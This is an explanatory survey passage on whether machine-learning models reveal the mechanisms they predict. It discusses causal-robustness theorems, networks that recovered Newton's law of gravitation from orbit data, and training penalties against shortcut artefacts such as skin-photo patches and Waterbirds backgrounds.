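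On this view a model doesn't have to resemble its target. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, compares machine-learning models to the highly idealised toy models that scientists have long used successfully. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, gives the example of some physicists who modelled fluids as points that move between the corners of a grid in discrete time steps. The model reproduces large-scale patterns of flow, but anyone who took the grid for a description of real fluids would draw false conclusions about what fluids are made of. Duede argues that there is no good general reason to think the units and weights of a deep network correspond to parts of its target, so scientists should read them with the same caution.

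Physicists know which features of the grid to ignore because they have an independent theory of fluids, but a scientist using a network to find out what matters has no such guide. The evidence that reduces link uncertainty therefore comes from outside the model, which is why Oh and Jin treat Sullivan's position as a concession. The two views differ in emphasis but recommend nearly the same thing in practice. Sullivan's version is useful for setting research budgets, because if the link is the main problem, another biological experiment may be worth more than a more detailed map of the network.

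### Reliability

Oh and Jin also consider a reply based on the work of the philosopher Durán, who defends a form of reliabilism. Reliabilists hold that a belief can be justified because it comes from a reliable process, even if nobody can explain the process. People trust thermometers in this way. If a model's predictions have proved right often enough, scientists may be justified in relying on them, whether or not the model works as nature does.

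Oh and Jin accept this for predictions. A chemist may reasonably believe AlphaFold 3 about where a ligand sits in a natural protein, given how often the model has been right. But she cannot learn from that record which contacts hold the ligand there, and when Masters and colleagues altered those contacts, the model often left the ligands in place. Reliability also depends on the conditions in which it was measured, so a pneumonia network that is reliable at Mount Sinai may not be reliable in Indiana.

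### What the data distribution can support

Freiesleben and colleagues agree that single weights in a network usually don't correspond to anything in the world, but they use statistical theory to argue that the whole model does represent something. If training minimises squared error, the best possible model outputs the average outcome for each combination of inputs. A good network approximates that model, so a scientist can use it to estimate properties of the distribution her data came from.

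They return to the researcher with the Portuguese school records. She wants to know the average mathematics grade of pupils with a given Portuguese grade, but her network uses all of a pupil's recorded attributes. If m(X) is the best prediction from all attributes X, and P is the Portuguese grade, the answer is

E[m(X) | P = p]

She takes the pupils whose Portuguese grade is p and averages the model's predictions for them. If there are three such pupils and the network predicts 10, 11 and 12, her estimate is 11. She can then repeat the calculation with retrained networks and different samples of pupils to see how much the estimate varies. In their example, the estimate was stable for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 out of 20 and very uncertain outside that range, where there were few pupils.

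This also partly addresses the problem of many models, because differences between retrained networks widen the confidence interval. But the interval depends on the strong assumption that the training method finds the best model on average, which Freiesleben and colleagues admit nobody can test. The work on simplicity bias gives a reason to doubt this assumption. If training regularly favours features that are easy to extract, retraining will repeat the same error, and the interval will be too narrow.

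Even a perfect estimate would describe only associations, which in the knee X-rays would include any link between clinic and beer drinking. Posner and colleagues recall a classic example from the philosophy of science. A model could calculate a flagpole's height with perfect accuracy from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height.

The method also cannot help where the data contain no relevant cases. If sick patients are never positioned like healthy ones, there is no average outcome to estimate for sick patients in that position, and models that make different predictions for them can all be optimal.

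### Agents that withstand interventions

A theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) at Google DeepMind seems to contradict Oh and Jin more directly. *Robust agents learn causal world models* proves that an agent that makes good decisions after a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A causal model specifies which variables influence which, and with what probabilities, so it also predicts what happens when somebody intervenes. A classifier counts as an agent here, since its decision is the label it predicts.

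The changes in the theorem are interventions that set, shift or flip a variable regardless of the values of the others, and random mixtures of such interventions. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain. The proof recovers the causal model by finding the mixtures at which the agent's best decision switches.

For example, an agent bets on whether Y is 0 or 1 without seeing any other variable. An experimenter sets X to 1 with probability p and otherwise sets Y to 0. If q is the chance that Y is 1 after she sets X to 1, the overall chance that Y is 1 is p × q. An optimal agent therefore switches its bet from 0 to 1 when p passes 0.5/q. If it switches at p = 0.625, then q = 0.8. A similar procedure with X set to 0 gives the chance that Y is 1 in that case. If the two chances differ, X influences Y.

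A slightly suboptimal agent might switch at p = 0.6, which would make the estimate of q 0.83. Richens and Everitt prove that, for agents close to optimal, the error in the recovered probabilities grows at most in proportion to how far the agent's decisions fall short of optimal. The recovered model may omit weak causal links.

This corrects one part of the argument, Oh and Jin's claim that agreement in behaviour determines nothing about structure. If the agreement extends to all these interventions, it determines which task-relevant variables influence which others, in almost every environment that meets the theorem's assumptions. It doesn't determine how each influence works. Both crystal networks would respond correctly if somebody added a row, but only one would produce that response by the same process as the crystal.

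The theorem is much less help to a scientist with an ordinary network. It requires good performance after interventions on every variable in the environment, including ones the agent never observes. Most medical networks have been tested at only a few other hospitals, and many did worse there. Such robustness is also hard to achieve from ordinary data. Richens and Everitt point out that images and labels alone generally cannot show whether the label causes the features or the reverse, and a model must get this right to stay accurate when both change.

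To confirm that a model was robust enough, the scientist would have to intervene on the phenomenon and record the results. Those experiments would themselves reveal many of the causal relations she hoped to learn from the model. Richens and Everitt illustrate why robustness requires causal knowledge with the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment. To keep assessing risk well without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. Good results on the old ward would not establish that the doctor knows this.

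Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes would still require some causal knowledge, though less complete. Their proof covers only tasks in which the decision does not affect the environment. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), covers agents whose actions do affect it, and proves that an optimal agent concerned only with immediate results need not learn how its environment responds to its actions. This fits the contrast between the Sudoku and gene expression networks, which seemed to learn rules only if their task required it.

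### Building the structure in during training

Posner and colleagues want models to acquire explanatory structure during training, and propose a design they call a mechanistic world model. It would contain a library of mechanisms, each a function with defined roles for its inputs and outputs. One mechanism might take a spring's stiffness and extension and return a force. The model would explain a new system by assigning that system's variables to the roles, so the same spring law could apply to a clock and a car. Training would minimise prediction error plus two penalties, one for complicated variables and mechanisms and one for failing to combine and reuse them.

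Preferring simplicity does not guarantee truth. The formula n(n + 1)/2 is more compact than adding up rows, which is what the crystal does. In the stars and moons example, position was probably the simpler rule. Requiring that a feature be reused across collections looks like a better safeguard, because a clinic marker that predicts beer drinking in one collection is unlikely to be useful in many others. This requirement would not exclude a confounder present in all of them.

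Oh and Jin object to building structure in for a different reason. If scientists restrict a model to the right causal structure, a faithful explanation may well describe the world, but the scientists supplied that part of the description themselves. The restriction also applies only down to a certain level of detail. Oh and Jin hold that a network cannot substitute positioning for disease if it has to estimate signs of disease first and base its diagnosis on that estimate alone. That seems too strong, because the network could still use positioning to make the estimate unless the data or some further constraint prevented it.

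The objection is weaker against Posner and colleagues than against a scientist who writes a specific mechanism into a network. They propose a general preference for simple, reusable mechanisms, and the network still has to learn the mechanisms themselves. That preference is also an assumption about nature, but it has served physics well. The larger difficulty, which Posner and colleagues acknowledge, is that no existing system fully realises their proposal. They also allow that larger predictive models might develop some of the same properties without it.

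Vinuesa and colleagues argue that networks which outperform human theories contain rich representations of physical phenomena, and that explanation methods combined with causal reasoning could turn these into human knowledge. Richens and Everitt are also hopeful, at least about controllers robust enough for their theorem to apply. But Vinuesa and colleagues warn that a heat map can create a false sense of understanding, and they want physical constraints and causal priors in training. They favour symbolic regression, which searches for short formulas, and would accept some loss of accuracy for a simpler mechanism.

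The main remaining dispute is how much of the true mechanism scientists can recover from a network trained only to predict. This is hard to settle with X-rays or cells because nobody knows the full mechanism. McCloskey and colleagues could recognise a wrong binding rule only because they had invented the right one. Planetary motion is a natural case where the right law is known, and researchers have trained networks on it with and without built-in physics.

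## Planetary orbits learned with and without built-in physics

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from a law about forces. Any two bodies attract each other with a force

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. By Newton's second law of motion, a body's acceleration is the force on it divided by its mass. By his third law, the two bodies pull on each other equally hard in opposite directions.

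For a single planet, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's laws give nearly the same predictions. But only Newton's laws predict what would happen if the star were heavier or if another large body came close. A network that predicts orbits well might have learned something like either of these, or neither.

### A transformer trained on simulated orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each had one star and up to ten planets, and the simulation ignored the planets' pull on each other. The researchers recorded positions every week or every six months and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The network then predicted the next bins much as a language model predicts the next word. The training data contained 20 billion tokens, the model's units of input.

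On held-out solar systems, the predictions had an R² (the share of the variation they account for) above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, their squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

### The inductive bias probe

To see whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues tested how it extrapolated from a small amount of new information. They call this test an inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes in the previous sections, it retrains the network itself.

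A game that the researchers also used shows the idea most simply. A piece starts on the first of five positions in a line and can move right, move left or stay. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end on the second position. The researchers give every position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a trained network on a few labelled sequences. A network that keeps track of the position should give these two sequences the same label. The researchers repeat this many times with new random labels and measure how often sequences with the same final position get the same prediction, and how often sequences with different final positions get different ones.

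For orbits, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, instead of the position of the piece. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples labelled by its own linear function of the state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each. They then compared the copies' predictions for pairs of new inputs with those of an "oracle", a simple model given the true state directly. The network did poorly, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

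Part of this test was arguably unfair. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier star, so the network could not infer this mass from the positions. The result was still poor when the researchers trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal both masses, and used an easier version of the probe that supplied two labelled points from every test orbit.

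Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest an explanation. When they fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, the networks often got pieces wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. To predict the next move, the networks had needed to track only enough of the board to work out which moves were legal. Similarly, predicting a planet's next position may not require a representation of forces.

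### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force at the remaining points poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression to look for a short formula that described its predictions.

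Their program, PySR, combines variables, constants and operations such as addition, multiplication and cosine into many candidate formulas, then repeatedly modifies the better ones. It favours formulas that fit well for their length. The researchers gave it the true masses and distances and asked for a formula that reproduced the network's predicted forces. They did this for five random samples, which they call galaxies, and got five different formulas. Two of them were

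F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², but the first formula does not include the distance r. As a control, the researchers ran the same search on forces predicted by an oracle that looked up the two most similar known states. The search returned Newton's law for all five samples, so it could find the law.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That may go too far, because all five samples came from the same test set and the same fine-tuned network. If the network's predictions do not follow any short formula, the search will fit whatever pattern is strongest in each sample, so the formulas will differ even if the network always does the same thing. None of the five formulas resembles the law of gravity, which is more informative than their differences.

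### Whether fine-tuning erased the physics

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the fine-tuning test destroyed the structure it was meant to detect. Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so the network that fails to predict forces is no longer the one that predicted orbits. They repeated the orbit experiment with the trained weights left unchanged, using a linear probe to read the force from the activations. The readout followed the inverse-square law, even for systems outside the training distribution. They report correlations above 0.90 for these readouts, compared with about 0.05 where fine-tuning had destroyed the structure.

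They also examined how fine-tuning changed the deeper layers. The network lowered its loss by discarding quantities that change during an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relying on constants such as mass. This fits the earlier results fairly well, since three of the five formulas that Vafa and colleagues found contain a mass but no distance.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues found that a network that had failed to learn the dynamics of a simulated supernova still predicted the gas's internal energy fairly accurately after fine-tuning.

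The two studies are compatible. A linear probe shows that the network contains information about the force, while the inductive bias probe shows that the network does not rely on that information when learning something new from a few examples. Neither method would be enough for a scientist who doesn't know the law. Internò and colleagues had to know that force was the quantity to read out, and a scientist who fine-tuned the network as Vafa and colleagues did would have ended up with a formula containing a cosine of a cosine instead of the law.

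### Graph networks with messages

Several years earlier, other researchers had recovered the right laws from networks with a more suitable structure. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, simulated four or eight particles that attracted or repelled each other, and trained graph networks to predict their accelerations. Such a network works in three steps:

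1. A small neural network receives the properties of two particles, such as their masses and positions, and computes a list of numbers called a message from one to the other.
2. The model adds up all the messages that each particle receives.
3. Another small neural network computes the particle's acceleration from this sum and the particle's own properties.

This resembles Newtonian mechanics, with messages in place of forces. But Cranmer and colleagues built in only the assumptions that particles influence each other in pairs and that these influences add up. They did not impose Newton's second or third law. Each small network could learn any function, and the message from A to B did not have to be the opposite of the message from B to A.

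Whether the messages became forces depended on how tightly the researchers constrained them. The table shows the prediction error and the match between messages and true forces for gravity in two and three dimensions. The last column gives the number of simulations, out of eight, in which symbolic regression recovered the right law. These simulations covered two kinds of gravity, electric charges and springs.

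| Messages | Prediction error | R² with the true force | Laws recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers | 1.6 and 4.0 | 0.004 and 0.002 | 0 of 8 |
| 100 numbers, with a penalty on their size | 1.2 and 3.4 | 0.990 and 0.977 | 6 of 8 |
| 2 or 3 numbers, to match the dimensions | 1.6 and 3.6 | 0.993 and 0.994 | 8 of 8 |

In two dimensions, the unrestricted network predicted gravity exactly as well as the one with the shortest messages, but its messages were almost unrelated to force. This is a concrete example of Oh and Jin's argument about equally accurate models, in a case where the true law is known and can be used for comparison.

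An earlier paper, Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, sketches why short messages help. Leaving mass aside, let g be the function that turns the summed messages into the net force. Suppose the model is right for any number of particles. With one neighbour that sends the message e₁, it must give the force f₁, so g(e₁) = f₁. With another neighbour alone, g(e₂) = f₂. When both are present, their forces add, so

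g(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂ = g(e₁) + g(e₂)

So g must be linear. If g is also invertible and each message has as many components as a force, the messages are the true forces up to a fixed linear transformation, such as a rotation.

A network with longer messages can learn a shortcut. It can put each neighbour's properties into the message and compute the forces later, using a method that works only for the number of particles in the training data. The 2019 experiments fit this explanation. The researchers trained networks on systems with four or six bodies and tested them on systems with more. The error rose sharply for networks with long messages but stayed much lower for those with messages of two or three numbers.

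### From messages to a formula

Symbolic regression had an easier job with these short messages than with the transformer's predictions. For each level of complexity, which roughly counts the symbols in a formula, the program returned the best formula it had found for one component of the message. For gravity in two dimensions, the list included these three:

| Formula | Complexity | Mean absolute error |
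|---|---|---|
| −184 Δy / r² | 8 | 914 |
| −142 m₂Δy / r³ | 12 | 160 |
| (2.78 − 152 m₂Δy) / r³ | 14 | 131 |

Here m₂ is the neighbour's mass and Δy is its distance along one axis. Cranmer and colleagues choose the formula with the largest drop in the logarithm of the error for each added unit of complexity. From the first formula to the second, the drop per unit is (log 914 − log 160) / 4, or about 0.44, the largest on the full list. From the second to the third, it is only 0.10. The second formula divides by r³, but one factor of r combines with Δy to give the direction of the pull, so the pull's strength falls as 1/r², as in Newton's law.

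The network was essential to this. When the researchers ran symbolic regression directly on the raw data for six particles, it returned a meaningless formula that fitted badly. The whole system has far too many possible formulas to search, whereas the message function involves only two particles at a time.

### Thirty years of the solar system

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) applied this approach to our solar system. They took the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) from NASA's HORIZONS system, at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained on the first 30 years and used the last three for validation. Solar-system data are harder to work with than simulated particles because the forces differ enormously in size and the data don't include the masses.

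Lemos and colleagues put in more physics than Cranmer and colleagues had:

- **Newton's third law.** The network computes one force for each pair of bodies and assigns the exact opposite to the other body.
- **Newton's second law.** The model adds up the forces on a body and divides by a single adjustable number that belongs to that body. This number therefore plays the part of its mass.
- **Symmetries of space.** The network receives only the displacements between bodies, so its output cannot depend on where the solar system is. The researchers also rotated the whole system at random during training, which discourages the network from treating any direction as special but doesn't prevent it.

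They also expressed distances and forces on a logarithmic scale, which made the huge range of values easier to learn. They did not build in how force depends on distance or mass, and the only mass they specified was the Sun's, which they set to 1.

After training, the predicted accelerations were off by about 0.2%, and the masses by 9.1% on average. The researchers then recorded the network's forces for 500 pairs of bodies and ran PySR on them, allowing only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The best-scoring formula of the more than a hundred million it tried was Newton's law of gravitation, with a value of G close to the true one. When they replaced the network with this formula and refitted the masses, the average error fell to 1.6%.

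The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from. The network's orbits drifted away from the real ones after several months, while the formula with the refitted masses was as accurate over three years as Newtonian gravity with the correct masses. The remaining mass errors were largest for bodies that barely affect the others, such as Saturn's small moon Phoebe. This is expected because a body's mass cancels out of its own acceleration and can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies.

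### Two time steps or a hundred

Lemos and colleagues wrote Newton's laws of motion into the network. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked whether a transformer could learn about forces with much less help. They made three changes to Vafa and colleagues' approach.

The first concerned the 7,000 bins. At the start of training, each bin has its own random list of numbers, so two neighbouring bins are as unrelated as two at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn which bins are close together, and the original network had learned this only partly, since a linear probe on its lists recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.86. A network that represents distances inaccurately will struggle with a law that depends on distance, so Liu and colleagues represented the coordinates as numbers instead of bins.

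This created another problem, which may be why Vafa and colleagues got better results with bins. When a network predicts many steps ahead, each prediction becomes an input for the next, and small errors can send the predicted planet into the star or off to infinity. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the positions during training, so the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every training set size they tried.

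Finally, they varied the context, meaning the number of past positions that the network could use. Newton's laws need only two. If Δt is the time between positions, the next position is approximately

2 × current − previous + Δt² × acceleration

Suppose a planet moves in a circular orbit at distance 1 from its star, in units where its speed and its acceleration towards the star are also 1. With Δt = 0.2, it might be at (0.980, −0.199) at one step and (1, 0) at the next. Without gravity, it would then continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity adds 0.04 × (−1, 0), which gives (0.980, 0.199) and matches the true position to three decimal places.

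With two positions, the straight-line prediction lacks only the effect of gravity. With a hundred, the network can instead infer the planet's ellipse and continue along it. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both the gravitational force and the ellipse's parameters, and took the best result from any layer.

| Context | R² for the force | R² for the parameters of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
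| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Intermediate contexts gave intermediate results. The researchers call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context network Keplerian. An R² of 0.9 is still high, so the difference is one of precision. These probes also don't show which quantities the networks use. Because the simulated star had the same mass in every orbit, the short-context network could learn how gravity depends on distance but not how it depends on mass.

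### The better predictor was the Keplerian one

The network with the long context made more accurate predictions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise. The formula above doubles any error in the current position, whereas fitting an ellipse to a hundred positions averages out much of the error. A scientist who chose the network with the lower error on held-out orbits would pick the Keplerian one, and a faithful explanation of it would describe ellipses and leave out forces.

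*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Kepler's ellipse as a real gain in understanding over a model that draws a smooth curve through the recorded positions. The ellipse also correctly describes the orbit of one planet around one star, so it differs from a shortcut such as identifying cows by the grass behind them. It becomes a shortcut only when the task changes, for instance when a passing star pulls the planet off its ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would cope better with conditions outside its training data.

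Accuracy is sometimes a good guide to which network a scientist can learn from, as it often was in Cranmer's experiments. The network with a penalty on its messages had the lowest prediction error in most simulations, and its messages usually corresponded to forces.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins and trained transformers to estimate physical quantities, such as force or angular momentum, alongside the next position. Estimating these quantities more accurately did not reliably improve forecasts. Training on angular momentum did improve long forecasts, even though the network did not use its estimate when generating them. They conclude that built-in physics has to help a model generate future states as well as represent physical quantities.

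### How much was put in

The successful networks all had help from people who knew the answer, so it is fair to ask how much the networks discovered. This criticism predates the use of deep learning to study orbits. In 2009, Schmidt and Lipson reported that their program had found laws of motion in recordings of pendulums and other devices "without any prior knowledge about physics". Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, examined the program's rule for scoring formulas and concluded that this claim appeared to be false.

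The scoring rule compared how two variables changed relative to each other in the data with how the formula predicted they would change. For systems with more than two variables, however, the published definition of the predicted value included the measured one, and everything else cancelled out, so every formula got a perfect score. Hillar and Sommer worked out a modified rule that could have produced the reported results. It rewarded formulas for satisfying an equation that follows from Newton's second law or from Hamilton's equations, a later formulation of the same mechanics. If the program used this rule, physics was built into its scoring. But Hillar and Sommer had to infer which rule it had used, and the journal *Science* rejected their comment.

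*Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (2025) makes a similar point about networks that learn only a system's energy or a related quantity and derive the motion from it. The equations of motion are built into the architecture, so the networks can only learn theories of that form. The paper proposes a model that also learns the equations of motion, though it still relies on the principle of stationary action, a general principle of physics.

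One way to judge such cases is to ask which results could have come out differently. Cranmer's graph networks used the same architecture to recover an inverse-square law from one simulation, a 1/r law from another and a spring law from a third, so the inverse square came from the data. Newton's third law was built into Lemos's model, which would have produced equal and opposite forces whatever the planets did. If the planets had violated the law, the model could only have predicted badly. Lemos and colleagues recovered the formula for gravity, but only by assuming Newton's laws of motion. They acknowledge that their result was possible only with such prior knowledge, and write that nobody can discover a theory without some assumptions.

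Their data also contain some physics, because NASA calculates the positions in HORIZONS from orbits that scientists have fitted to observations using known laws, including gravity. Recovering Newton's law from these positions is therefore less impressive than recovering it from the observations themselves, although the network still had to find the formula.

Researchers sometimes build in nearly the whole answer. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) used another symbolic regression program to describe how the Moon's motion departs from uniform circular motion. In one run, the input was M, an angle that grows steadily with time, and the program could use any function. In another, the researchers restricted it to trigonometric functions and supplied sin(M), sin(2M) and sin(3M) as inputs. The known answer is a sum of such terms, so the program had little left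 to find except their coefficients.

Liu's networks relied on known physics in a less obvious way. The researchers chose a context of two positions because they knew that Newton's laws need two, and they recognised success because they knew to probe for force. Without that knowledge, they would have had no reason to prefer the short context based on its predictions, which were worse. The published abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* emphasises that the built-in assumptions "do not need to know that much about the underlying law", and a context of two positions indeed doesn't contain the inverse-square law. But Liu and colleagues list the need to know what to look for as a limitation, and Vafa and colleagues say much the same of the inductive bias probe, which can only test a theory that somebody has already proposed.

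Every learning method has some inductive bias, so researchers can choose their assumptions but cannot avoid making any. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) argues this for physics and warns that strict constraints can introduce errors. For example, an imperfect detector can break a symmetry that holds in nature, and a network that enforces the symmetry exactly then cannot represent the measurements correctly. With orbits, such an error would probably show up as poor predictions. It is harder to notice when the data are noisy and many explanations fit, as with biological networks shaped by known pathways.

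The best answer to the charge of circularity is a result that nobody knew beforehand. Cranmer and colleagues looked for one in a simulation of dark matter, the invisible matter that makes up most of the mass in the universe. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict the density around a halo from the masses and positions of its neighbours. Symbolic regression on their graph network gave a new formula with an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula scientists had designed by hand.

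They then repeated the process without the densest fifth of the halos and found a formula of the same form. The formula still worked on the halos they had left out, with an error of 0.089, but the network began to fail, with an error of 0.142. The new formula is more similar to the hand-designed one than it looks, because the hand-designed formula adds up the mass within a fixed distance, and the new one divides each neighbour's contribution by a term that grows with roughly the twentieth power of distance, which has almost the same effect as a cutoff. Cranmer and colleagues left the physical interpretation of the other differences to a later study.

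## Training a model to ignore known artefacts

The networks that recovered Newton's law of gravitation relied on physics that people already knew. No comparable law describes what skin cancer looks like in a photograph, but any dermatologist knows that a coloured sticker beside a mole isn't a symptom. This knowledge excludes one wrong rule without supplying the right one. Researchers can use it to add a penalty to the loss for using the sticker, or they can train the network to perform well on examples where the sticker is misleading. If the artefact comes from the measuring process, they can also train a separate model of it and remove its contribution.

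### A penalty on forbidden inputs

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, start by having someone mark the inputs that should not matter. The mark Aᵢ is 1 if pixel i is forbidden in a given image and 0 if it is not. For each image, the loss is then

−Σ yₖ log ŷₖ + λ₁ × Σ (Aᵢ × ∂(Σ log ŷₖ)/∂xᵢ)²

and training adds this up over all images, together with λ₂ × Σ θⱼ².

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The network's probability for class k is ŷₖ, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the term is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The second term measures how much a small change in each forbidden pixel xᵢ would change the summed log probabilities of the classes. Pixels with Aᵢ = 0 don't contribute. The last term is a common penalty on large weights θⱼ, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two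 penalties.

For example, suppose a linear classifier with two classes gives a forbidden pixel a weight of w, and p is its probability for the first class. The gradient inside the brackets is then w(1 − 2p). With w = 2 and p = 0.9, it is −1.6, which adds 2.56 to the sum that λ₁ multiplies. Reducing w to zero removes the penalty. The penalty is also zero when p = 0.5, so it has no effect on images about which the classifier is completely undecided.

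Ross and his co-authors could instead have rewarded large gradients on the relevant pixels. They decided against it because a confident network should often have small gradients there too, and nobody knows in advance how large they ought to be.

Accuracy on held-out data does not help in choosing λ₁, because those data contain the same artefact. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal, which meant a value of 1,000 in most of their experiments. If λ₁ is much larger, the network stops learning the task and performs no better than chance.

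The researchers tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly, but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as forbidden, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level of a network trained on digits without squares.

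### Patches on skin photographs

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to a real artefact in *Interpretations are Useful*. Of their 21,654 photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), 19,372 show benign lesions, such as moles, and 2,282 show cancers. The artefact is a colourful patch that appears in about half of the benign photographs and none of the cancer photographs.

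CDEP replaces the gradient with contextual decomposition, which scores the contribution of a whole group of pixels. At each layer, it splits the network's activations into a part from the chosen pixels and a part from everything else. At the output, the two parts add up to the network's score. Training penalises the difference between the chosen pixels' part of the score and a target value, which is zero for a patch. CDEP needs less memory than the gradient penalty, which computes gradients of gradients.

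A program marked the patches automatically by dividing each photograph into segments and selecting those whose colour was far from that of typical white skin. The table shows the average AUC over three runs.

| Training | AUC on test images without patches | AUC on all test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, leaving out photographs with patches | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
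| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.94 |

CDEP did best, but it was only 0.01 better than leaving out the photographs with patches, which requires no new method. The gradient penalty may have done poorly partly because of its settings. It needed so much memory that Rieger and colleagues had to use small batches and a very low learning rate, and they could not search widely for better values.

Neither column shows whether a network ignores the patches. No cancer in the data has a patch, so a network that classifies every lesion with a patch as benign would not score any lower on this test. The higher scores on all images are not evidence of the shortcut either, because the network that never saw a patch in training also scored higher on all images. The lesions photographed with patches may be easier to classify.

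### Whether the penalty changes the model

After training with CDEP, heat maps showed less attribution to the patches. This is weak evidence that the model ignores them, because heat maps poorly distinguish models with a shortcut from those without one, and a penalty on attributions directly encourages such maps.

A network can incur no gradient penalty and still rely on the patch. Let s be the strength of a patch, from 0 for no patch to 1 for a complete one, and suppose the network's output drops sharply when s passes 0.5. Every training photograph has s = 0 or s = 1, where the output is flat, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero. Adding a patch would still reverse the diagnosis. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* that gradient-based attributions describe a model only loosely, so training on them may miss the rule the model uses.

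A better check is to change the artefact and see whether the predictions change. The experiment on digits with grey squares did this, and the penalty clearly altered the network's behaviour. When Rieger and her co-authors repeated the experiment, ordinary training gave 60.1% accuracy, while the gradient penalty, CDEP and a third method each gave between 97% and 99%.

In a harder version of the task, Rieger's team coloured the digits themselves. Each digit had its own colour in training, and the colours were inverted for the test. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so the researchers couldn't mark a region for the model to ignore. They used CDEP to penalise the contribution of single pixels, since one pixel has a colour but no shape. The model still got most answers wrong, but its accuracy was 31.0%, compared with 0.2% for both ordinary training and the gradient penalty, and 10% for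 guessing.

CDEP has not been tested on skin photographs that show a cancer with a patch. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) made such images by inserting patches into 821 photographs of cancers. A normally trained ResNet18 recognised 57% of the cancers without a patch but only 37% of those with one. The same test on a network trained with CDEP would show how much of the shortcut the penalty had removed.

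### Waterbirds and the worst group

Marking pixels requires knowing where the artefact is, and it can be easier to record only whether each example has it. Researchers can then divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and presence or absence of the artefact, and measure accuracy in each group. The lowest accuracy is called the worst-group accuracy.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard test, Waterbirds, which places photographs of birds on new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, about 95% of each type are on the matching background, and only 56 images show a waterbird on land.

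Le and colleagues varied the share of training images with mismatched backgrounds, such as a waterbird on land, while keeping the total number of images fixed. When half of the backgrounds were mismatched, a ResNet18 recognised 84% of waterbirds on land and 83% of those on water. With the usual 5%, it recognised 46% and 91%, and with none, 22% and 94%. The same birds appeared on both backgrounds in the test, so the gap cannot be due to some birds being harder to recognise.

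Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which 56 images out of 4,795 contribute little. Group-robust training, usually called group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), instead minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest average loss:

minimise over θ: the maximum over groups g of the average loss in g

Switching to the worst group at every step makes training unstable, so the algorithm gives each group a weight and adjusts the weights gradually.

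1. It takes a training example and computes the loss.
2. It multiplies the weight of that example's group by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. It updates the network as usual, but multiplies the gradient by the group's weight.

Suppose two groups have weights of 0.5 each and losses of 0.1 and 1.5, and η is 1. After one update for each group, the weights are about 0.2 and 0.8. An example in the second group now counts four times as much in training as one in the first.

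### When the network memorises the exceptions

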